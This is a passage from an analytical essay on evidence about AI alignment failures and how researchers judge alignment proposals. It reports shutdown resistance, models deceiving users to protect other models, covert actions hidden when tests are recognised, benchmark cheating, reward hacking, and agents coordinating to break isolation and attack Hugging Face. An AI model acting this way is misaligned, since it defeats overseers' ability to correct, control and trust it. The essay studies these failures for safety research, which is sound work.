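These results show that capable models do not always resist shutdown, and that instructing them to allow it does not always work. Even if a model never fails in 1,000 runs, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate in that test is below about 0.3 per cent. Google DeepMind's team accept that a larger sample or a modified environment might bring the resistance back. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog in a room with a shutdown button. Explicit instructions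 to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

### Why the models resisted

Google DeepMind's team argue that confusion about priorities explains the resistance more simply than a drive to survive, although they don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. The user had asked for answers to the maths problems, and shutting down would stop the model from submitting them. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The team then told the model, in their clearest wording, that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and it still complied every time. In another test, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied in every run even though the instructions did not give shutdown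 priority.

Gemini also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was a trick and part of the real challenge. It did so in a third of the runs where it failed after a bare warning, and in 89 per cent of the rarer failures that followed an advance instruction. Some apparent resistance may therefore be an attempt to solve a puzzle.

In the online discussion of these results, one critic argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. In his view, the results with clearer instructions showed only that current models give more weight to explicit instructions than to this kind of reasoning. He argued that developers can't add a sentence to the prompt for every harmful means a system might find useful, as they can for shutdown. A member of the team answered that, to behave this way, the models needed only to notice that this shutdown would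 stop this task. He said the experiment did not rule out a more general tendency to preserve themselves, but he no longer counted it as evidence for one.

The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether such reasoning will spread to other situations as models improve, which the experiment can't settle. The results fit Thornley's First Theorem, since the models interfered when more running time would help them finish and stopped once they had finished. But the experiment doesn't test the theorem, because nobody knows whether the models meet its conditions.

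Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, since a survival drive and a misread instruction can produce the same actions. The team therefore relied on the model's reasoning as well as its behaviour. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* reports a similar argument from the psychologist Peter J. Marshall. He says a rabbit running from a fox and a model editing a shutdown script both keep something going, but continuing may not mean the same thing in both cases. He considers it an open question why some resistance remained in the larger experiment even after clear instructions.

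Thorstad adds that Palisade's models faced a harmless task in a single study, and that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. Fangcun AI has since found some resistance in DeepSeek as well, which weakens the objection about Grok 4, but its test used almost the same task.

Other experiments are harder to explain by a model's eagerness to finish its task. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which seven models received a task that would lead to another AI model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect it, in some cases by deceiving the user or disabling the shutdown. In a separate test by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford, described in *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, and did so more often when the shutdown seemed final. But Gemini complied even when it expected to be wiped.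 Neither self-preservation nor eagerness to finish a task explains why a model would disobey its instructions to protect another system. The models may be imitating loyalty described in their training data, but these results don't show whether that is the reason.

### Training a model not to scheme

Unlike instructions, which change what a model does in one conversation, training can change its behaviour generally. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt with the testing company Apollo Research to train models not to scheme, that is, not to hide their real goals. The researchers could not observe hidden goals directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task.

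Researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and treat doubtful cases as violations. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training environments.

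| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3, covert actions | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini, covert actions | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations typical of real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Training removed about 97 per cent of the covert actions in both models, so capable models do not have to deceive at some fixed rate. The result is evidence of a tendency that training can reduce, rather than a limit like Carnot's, which no improvement to an engine can change.

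After training, the model still acted covertly in 0.4 per cent of tests, and some of the remaining failures were serious. At that rate, a model handling a million similar tasks would act covertly about 4,000 times. Deception in ordinary conversations fell by only about half. OpenAI measured this deception by a different method and doesn't fully understand why it fell less.

One possible reason is that the model had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from its written reasoning, covert actions became more common, and when they inserted such remarks, covert actions became rarer. The anti-scheming training had also made the model more aware of being tested. Ordinary capability training has the same effect, and in a later post OpenAI reports that reasoning about being evaluated increased during such training in o3 and newer models.

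As an invented example, suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.4 per cent, although the rate in real use is 10 per cent. They would get the same measurement from a model that recognised no tests and acted covertly in 0.4 per cent of situations.

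The edited reasoning supports one assumption of Santos-Grueiro's theorem on behavioural tests, that a system may respond to signs that it is being tested. The theorem also assumes that a misaligned system behaves perfectly in every test, but these models misbehaved in some of theirs. OpenAI still warns that training against scheming may either remove it or teach a model to hide it better, and that the two outcomes look the same from outside. The researchers read the model's reasoning to tell them apart, which helps only as long as training gives the model no incentive to disguise that reasoning.

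### A measurement that depends on cheating

Cheating on tests also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

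METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

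| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model and its recorded actions are the same in every row. METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

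The cheating is consistent with the theorems on proxies, because a score on hidden tests is a proxy for the ability to do the work. Skalse and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether training will ever produce a policy that such a proxy ranks too high, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows that it sometimes does. But METR did not vary how strongly the model was optimised, so its results don't test the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

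METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents in which the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If future models showed far fewer such faults, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, a falling rate of faults is good evidence only if outsiders can also check how the developer reduced it, which requires access to the developer's internal systems.

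OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

### Motive and scope in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did and why. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

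The agents seem to have been trying mainly to get a passing score. They wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Stealing the answers was less important to them. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible and believed the scorer would check whether they had solved them in the intended way, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and took part anyway. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

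This incident was reward hacking on a large scale, and it fits the thesis of instrumental convergence. The agents sought outside access, credentials and help from other agents, all of which were useful for getting a better score. The findings on motive can be explained without assuming that the agents wanted power for its own sake. The incident does not test the theorems on power-seeking, because those count how many reward functions favour a given action, while the incident involved only one group of related models in one evaluation.

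Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results could help others. They often had little to lose, since agents recruiting for these experiments tended to approach those that had almost used up their budget, and some volunteers already expected disqualification. Even so, modelling each agent as a separate maximiser of its own reward would not fully predict this behaviour.

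Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. The agents read the same messages and put pressure on one another, and a single internal model accounted for most of the activity, so these were not 533 independent trials. GPT-5.6 Sol contributed only about 5 per cent of the activity. The 90 per cent figure also leaves out the many agents that never found the board.

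The investigation covered about a week. OpenAI set its scope, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The records were also imperfect, since about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, though the cases that METR found were small and obvious tests.

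One incident is enough to refute the claim that a developer's intention to isolate agents will keep them within their assigned task. But it doesn't show how often agents generally break out, so it can't be used to predict what another model would do.

### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

The strongest evidence that such failures can be reduced comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten failures, one at a time, including deception, reward hacking, power-seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The automated researchers read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. They then checked the score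 and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance a method closed. If the untrained model got 0.6 on a test and the trained one got 0.8, the method closed half of the gap, since (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. For each failure, the automated researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of this score over three to five tests. The mean is zero if any score is zero, so a method could not succeed by improving on one test and making no progress on another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

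For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they helped with almost every failure in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the automated researchers optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, as one would expect when a proxy covers too little.

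These results show that some training can reduce such failures, but Chen and colleagues did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, though developers often train models that way.

Chen and colleagues also found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Others copied the format of the tests into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

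In a further experiment, closer to how developers might use this in practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent for alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The 65 per cent score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 had used to select its solution, so it is weaker evidence of general improvement than the results on unseen tests in the main experiment.

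### Failures that nobody targeted

Chen and colleagues tested whether a method for reducing deception also worked on an unfamiliar test of deception, which is different from testing whether it prevents a failure nobody has thought of. They acknowledge that automated researchers have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. For instance, the ten failures do not include coordination among agents, which was central to the Hugging Face incident.

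Reducing one failure can also make another worse. For example, some training that makes a model more consistent can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. When Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to work on all ten failures together, they therefore rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of them. This check would not have detected a solution that worsened a failure outside those ten.

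One proposal is to train a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of systems, using the histories of earlier ones. Another is to build software that could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Both would shorten the time between a failure's first appearance and the first attempt to fix it, but the software could only help once somebody had noticed the failure.

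Public tests also determine which research people can safely automate. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automation is risky for alignment work that has no clear test and depends on judgements people find hard to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if none of the systems is scheming. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. Chen and colleagues' success does not count against this argument, because they chose failures that already had good tests.

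## How researchers dismiss alignment proposals in practice

When researchers have a good test for a failure, they can try a remedy and measure its effect. Proposals for aligning systems far more capable than today's usually can't be tested this way, so researchers have to judge them by reading them. Experienced researchers often stop reading after a page or two, and they seldom cite a theorem as the reason.

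### A long plan without a stated trick

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a post on the forum LessWrong about handing alignment research over to AI agents. He expected that people would eventually be unable to follow what their agents were doing, and he described conditions under which removing human overseers would be safer than keeping them. These included that the agents had behaved safely in tests resembling their future work, and that developers had good evidence the agents were not faking. Each generation of agents could then test and approve a slightly more capable one.

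A chain like this seems to become less reliable with each handover. If each handover has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the agents safe, and nobody can repair a failure, the chance of staying safe through ten handovers is only about 60 per cent. Clymer answered that safety might behave like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after each nudge, because the agents would notice and correct a small problem before the next change. He wrote that he did not know whether this happens in practice.

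Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the field's best-known pessimists, asked for a much shorter argument. In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he assumed that people cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, and wanted a simple principle that would still justify trusting an AI system's arguments. When a long, complicated paper didn't explain the key problem and its solution at the start, he said, his basic guess was that its author was like a perpetual-motion inventor whose machine had become so complicated that he had lost track of how the conservation laws applied to it.

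Clymer replied that developers could begin with an AI system that does the work Yudkowsky would do in a few months, and have it help create one that does twice as much, and so on. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, up to 140. Clymer accepted the comparison after changing "controlling" to "creating". Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could train a system to simulate him without the system becoming dangerous. Clymer said he wouldn't be surprised if it did become dangerous, and that preventing this was most of the problem people had to solve. In response to the demand for a short argument, they had identified the hard step, but they disagreed about whether researchers could manage it.

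The commenter Noosphere89 took the comparison as a claim that such plans are impossible. He replied that the evidence for thermodynamics exceeds the evidence against any alignment proposal by "billions or trillions of bits", where each bit doubles the odds. Nobody has measured this, but the gap is certainly enormous. He also doubted that anyone would prove strong no-go theorems about alignment, because neural networks are so flexible that it is hard to prove anything, good or bad, about what they will do.

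In a 2023 dispute on Twitter, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope told Liron Shapira, who campaigns about AI risk, that it was "completely ridiculous" to equate speculation about instrumental convergence and similar ideas with the evidence for thermodynamic laws. Shapira then defended the weaker claim that an AI system can have goals incompatible with people's, not that it will. He said developers therefore have to explain how they will hit the narrow target of compatible goals.

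Yudkowsky told Noosphere89 that he was asking for the plan for getting behaviour that one cannot verify, not saying that getting it was "against thermodynamics". Another participant explained that the comparison with inventors of perpetual motion machines was about how they hide the central difficulty from themselves, and that no theory rules out verifiably safe AI the way thermodynamics rules out those machines.

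On this reading, the comparison doesn't depend on a law of alignment, but it also justifies less. A reader with limited time has reason to stop reading a plan that lacks a key idea, but not to conclude that the plan would fail. Researchers have continued to develop such plans, and Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses what abilities and degree of alignment developers should look for before they defer to AIs, and how to test for both.

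### Asking which step does the work

Yudkowsky gave his reasons at length in *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026), an essay he mostly drafted in 2021. It begins with a man on a 1990s mailing list who designed a spaceship drive that needed no exhaust. Small masses circled inside a ring, faster on one side than the other, and the extra force on the fast side was supposed to push the ship forwards.

Suppose the ring contains a single 1 kg ball. It moves right along the top and left along the bottom, turning round at each end. The ship speeds it up from 1 to 3 metres per second at the top and slows it down again at the bottom.

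| Part of the circuit | Change in the ball's momentum (rightward, kg m/s) | Change in the ship's |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up at the top | +2 | −2 |
| Turning round on the right | −6 | +6 |
| Slowing down at the bottom | +2 | −2 |
| Turning round on the left | +2 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The inventor's explanation of the thrust mentioned only the difference between the two turns. When others pointed out what he had left out, he replied that he knew about it but had designed secret "compensators" to keep the forces from cancelling exactly, and that his spreadsheet showed a net thrust. Yudkowsky argues that one can know the spreadsheet is wrong without seeing it. Every interaction in known physics leaves total momentum unchanged, so any combination of interactions does too. An inventor with an answer would start with the one step that changes total momentum. If he starts by describing the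 wheels and gears, he probably hasn't understood the objection.

Carl Feynman, son of the physicist Richard Feynman, recalled a case where they did find the step. The builders of a machine meant to run on heat from the air wanted money to finish it. The half they had not yet built included a heat exchanger that would take in warm freon and cool air and put out hot freon and cold air. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in plans to build more capable AI systems and then have them solve alignment. Developers can check whether capabilities are improving, but he knows of no published proposal for checking whether the systems' answers about alignment are honest and correct.

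Yudkowsky recently put a question of this kind to Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. He asked how debate can produce reliable answers if the human judges it relies on make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 98 per cent of the time. If a persuasive fallacy lowers each judge's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further. Yudkowsky asked what property, other than unbiased judgement, the judges need that coin flips lack. By his account, Irving called it a good question and said he might have to get back to him.

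The theorem on prover–estimator debate assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct. One commenter on the essay replied that human alignment researchers also argue with each other and somebody has to decide who is right, so the difficulty isn't specific to debate. He thought that a judge who could eventually work out a good plan alone might get there much faster by listening to a debate. The theorem still depends on the assumption, but he was comparing debate with what people would otherwise do, not with a perfect procedure.

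Yudkowsky's evidence that groups judge arguments badly is weaker. He says that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, held an essay contest about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and gave every prize to essays arguing for later dates or lower risks. He contrasts these with an earlier essay of his own, whose reasoning he calls almost entirely right. A critic pointed out that this essay had also predicted that scaling up the GPT design would mostly lead to a plateau.

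Another commenter proposed that sceptics may use this method only if they can name an invariant, a quantity that every permitted step leaves unchanged, and then ask which step changes it. Somebody else objected that entropy isn't conserved, yet one can still ask a perpetual-motion inventor which step decreases it. The more general condition is that each step obeys some rule, and that the rules together make the goal unreachable.

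Physics has a no-go rule for dismissing proposals, but alignment generally doesn't. In the fable that gives the essay its name, mice plan to hang a bell on a cat, but no mouse can get near the cat for long enough. As one reader noted, this conclusion generalises from the mice's painful experience, and it leaves open setting a trap or persuading the cat's owners to attach the bell. Yudkowsky himself warns against demanding too simple an answer. A sceptic who asks a biologist to name the moment when a monkey gave birth to a non-monkey will never be satisfied, because the change happened in many small steps.

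He can also dismiss a proposal before finding a flaw in it. One proposal was to make a model less deceptive by training it to represent itself and others in similar ways. He wrote that it was "not obviously stupid on a very quick skim", that he would have to read it to find out where it was stupid, and that he rarely gave such a positive first review. Months later, a reader asked whether he had found the flaw, and another suggested one: the training compares how the model processes certain sentences, which may have little to do with how it thinks about itself. That objection is specific to the method, whereas his first review was based mainly on how often such proposals fail.

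### Plans that avoid the hard part

Nate Soares of MIRI, who had led the 2015 work on corrigibility, raised the same objection to many alignment plans in a 2022 post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will quickly extend to many new areas while its alignment will not, so methods that worked before will stop working. He calls this the sharp left turn and considers it the hard part of alignment. He summarised each plan, asked how it would deal with the sharp left turn, and concluded that most didn't address it.

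Soares's survey included Stuart Armstrong's work on extending an AI system's goals to new situations, and described it as having the system ask people to label ambiguous cases. Armstrong replied that this was a minor part of the method. His group wanted a system to generate several ways of extending its goals, including some that people would survive, and then choose among those. Soares had therefore rejected a different plan from the one Armstrong was working on, though Armstrong's method might still fail after a sharp left turn.

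Researchers can also reject the premise of the sharp left turn, which Soares argued for by analogy with human evolution, which produced people whose abilities grew beyond the goals evolution had "trained" them for. A researcher who expects AI abilities to grow more gradually will think that a plan for the gradual case addresses the main problem. Perpetual-motion inventors have no similar reply, because energy conservation applies to any machine they could build.

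### Rejecting a proposal with one failure story

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, rejects proposals more systematically. A builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and a breaker tries to describe a plausible situation in which the training produces a dangerous system. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to change the proposal. The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely, because ARC wants a method that works however the unknown facts about neural networks turn out.

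ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the diamond through cameras that a thief could tamper with. The builder proposes adding a reporter, a component that answers questions about what the system knows, and training it on cases where people can check the answers.

The breaker replies that training might produce an honest reporter, which reports what the system knows, or one that works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. On 10,000 training questions that people can answer correctly from the footage, both score 100 per cent. If a thief then puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, only the honest reporter will report the theft. If the builder adds a reward for simple reporters, the breaker can describe a system whose knowledge is so unlike a person's that translating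 it honestly takes more code than imitating the person.

In early 2022, ARC invited the public to play the builder. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, though nobody had solved the problem. A proposal could win by avoiding the failure stories ARC already knew, even if ARC could think of a new one. The contest rewarded ideas that made the breaker do more work. Schneier similarly encourages novices to learn how ciphers fail.

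The method resembles cryptanalysis in assuming the worst about an opponent, but cryptanalysts usually have to produce more than a story.

| Case | What the critic produced | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on SIKE | A program that recovers the key | Run it |
| Utility indifference | A calculation in which the agent builds an arm to press its own button | Redo the calculation |
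| Anti-scheming training | Recorded covert actions by trained models | Repeat the tests |
| ARC's diamond vault | A plausible account of what training might produce | Judge whether it is plausible |

The first three are demonstrated breaks, although the second holds only within a simple model and the third only for the models tested. For the diamond vault, researchers rely on agreement among experienced readers instead of a demonstration. Those readers may agree on a failure that would never happen, and so reject a method that works in practice. ARC accepts this risk because thinking up a failure story takes an afternoon, while building the relevant system may be impossible or unsafe. Cryptographers make a similar choice when they abandon a cipher because of an attack that is still far too slow to use, but they can count the steps in the attack.

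A proposal isn't necessarily safe because it has no known failure story. How much that counts in its favor depends on who has looked for one and for how long, and far fewer people have tried to break alignment proposals than have tried to factor large numbers.

### A claimed proof that nothing can work

Christiano has also had to judge a claim by Forrest Landry, a researcher working outside the field, that it is "100% possible to know" that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "100% impossible", by any present or future method. If Landry were right, a reader could reject every alignment proposal without reading it. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of research programmes in AI safety, spent months studying the argument and then promoted it on LessWrong.

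Christiano read one of Landry's overview essays and predicted that nearly all scientists would consider it crankery. He thought hardly anyone claims such certainty without a very clear argument, and that even "perpetual motion is 100 per cent impossible" would be an exaggeration, despite the many years of science behind it. In the essay, Landry referred to "our proof" and compared its technique to Galois theory, a branch of algebra used to prove results like Wantzel's on trisecting angles. Christiano found no such mathematics in the essay, only allusions to unstated limits. He also noted that one of its arguments, that nobody can predict an AI system's long-term effects on a complicated world, applies equally to having a child.

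He wrote that he was "very much in the market" for an impossibility proof, and that Landry's next step should probably be a clearer explanation.

Ellen accused him of a double standard. Christiano had written, when describing the research method that became builder–breaker, that "it feels to me like it should be possible" to avoid egregious misalignment. He had no proof, but the community accepted this as a basis for research. Landry compared his position to Kurt Gödel's, whose incompleteness proof was also long and unfamiliar. Landry also said he had included "100%" on purpose, to identify readers who reacted to the tone instead of the reasoning.

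The charge is partly fair, because failing to prove that alignment is impossible does not show that it is possible, and a company that builds a dangerous system needs better support than a researcher's feeling. But Landry claimed certainty, so he needed stronger support than Christiano, who had presented his view as a hunch. The comparison with Gödel also fails, because Gödel published his proof and specialists could check each step. Christiano asked for a link to Landry's proof. Ellen wrote that he had tried seven times to summarise the argument, and that each summary needed long private conversations before a few patient readers could follow it.

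In the later essay *The Control Problem*, Ellen suggests that AGI which stays safe in the long term could be "the perpetual motion machine of our time". The argument concerns machinery that can maintain and replace itself without people. Its parts need conditions that would kill humans, such as the temperatures above 1,400 °C at which manufacturers melt silicon. Ellen argues that parts will spread if their side effects help such parts persist, and that the planet will gradually come to suit machines instead of people. On this account, a control system could not prevent the change because it can detect and correct only a tiny share of the machinery's effects.

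The essay does not adequately support its last step. A thermostat controls almost none of the air's motion in a room, yet it keeps the room at 19 degrees because it only has to correct the temperature. A proof that humans could not survive would have to show that the effects dangerous to people are among those that no control system can correct. The essay omits formal reasoning for brevity, so it cannot serve as a no-go theorem, though it may identify a risk worth studying.

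### What people mean by "impossible"

Claims of impossibility have become more common as AI systems have caused more serious incidents. Some are plain errors. OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* correctly says that no program can check the safety of every other program, but then compares this to squaring the circle and describes it as a proof "that alignment is impossible". This doesn't follow, because a question that can't be settled for all programs can still be settled for some. The article itself mentions a program that divides 10 by 2 and prints the result. That program obviously halts, even though no method can determine this for all programs.

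The position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* is more careful than its title suggests. In it, Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues that people's intentions conflict and change, so there is no single target to align a system with. He adds that even with a fixed target, nobody could guarantee that a complex system would meet it in open-ended use, and that systems that did meet it could still cause harm together.

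For the second claim he cites worst-case hardness results like those of Katz and Agarwal. He accepts that these results leave open what can be guaranteed for restricted systems, but he thinks they are relevant because a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases. To the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough, he replies that small failure rates add up. A system that fails once in a million uses and is used a billion times a day fails a thousand times a day. How bad this is depends on whether a typical failure is a rude answer or a stolen password, and on whether one failure can spread.

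His third claim rests on experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, agents drifted from their default opinion to the opposite one because they conformed to their neighbours. In another, organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they don't yet show that perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned group.

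He uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can guarantee alignment once and for all. He accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, and he values alignment research as a form of risk control. His argument counts against a company that offers a permanent certificate of alignment, but not against one that claims to have made a particular failure rarer.

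Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, makes a similar distinction. In October 2026, after OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, he gave an interview that The Information published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо*, Russell said that people imagine the only solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with them and knows exactly what they want, and he called that goal unattainable. He first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it.

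Russell was rejecting a particular design, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Such a machine can cause harm by doing exactly what it was told, as when King Midas got his wish and his food turned to gold. Russell has long proposed building machines that are uncertain about their true objective. His essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences argues that such machines would be easier to control and more willing to defer, which is also the idea behind the off-switch game. He repeated the proposal in an interview for *TI pioneer*, an article by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR.

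His policy also assumes that developers can achieve some kind of safety. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he wants systems held back until their developers have demonstrated the necessary safety properties, as aircraft makers must. If he thought no system could have those properties, he would be asking for a permanent ban.

### Screening submissions written with AI

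Until recently, an outsider with a theory of alignment had to spend weeks writing it up. Now a chatbot can produce a long paper with definitions, theorems and references in minutes, and it often encourages the user to believe the theory. In mid-2025 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, reported that ten to twenty new users a day were submitting accounts of emergent or recursive processes they had discovered while talking to a language model. Most of the submissions seemed to be AI-written.

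LessWrong adopted a policy on AI-assisted writing in March 2025. It asks people who use AI to spend at least one minute checking and editing every 50 words, and forbids them to include claims they haven't verified or don't understand. Moderators hold new users to a stricter standard and reject many first posts without a detailed reply.

Other institutions have made similar changes. In October 2025 the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because AI had made them so quick to write.

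These rules work much like "don't roll your own crypto", since they rely on where a text comes from and how often such texts are worthless. They save moderators' time, but they will sometimes exclude a good idea from a newcomer who writes badly or needs help with English. To reduce that risk, the LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (September 2025) suggests that authors give their idea to a different model in a new conversation and ask for criticism without revealing that the idea is theirs. It also suggests that they state a result that would prove them wrong.

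Asking a model for its opinion is not enough to judge whether a proposal has merit. In the discussion of Clymer's plan, one commenter posted an assessment by OpenAI's o1 pro that described the central idea as "intriguing" and "pragmatic". A moderator who received the same polite, fluent assessment of a worthless proposal could not easily have recognized the problem from it. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers showed that AI-produced research can have value, but those systems had to improve scores on tests they had never seen. A forum moderator has no such score for a new theory of superintelligence.
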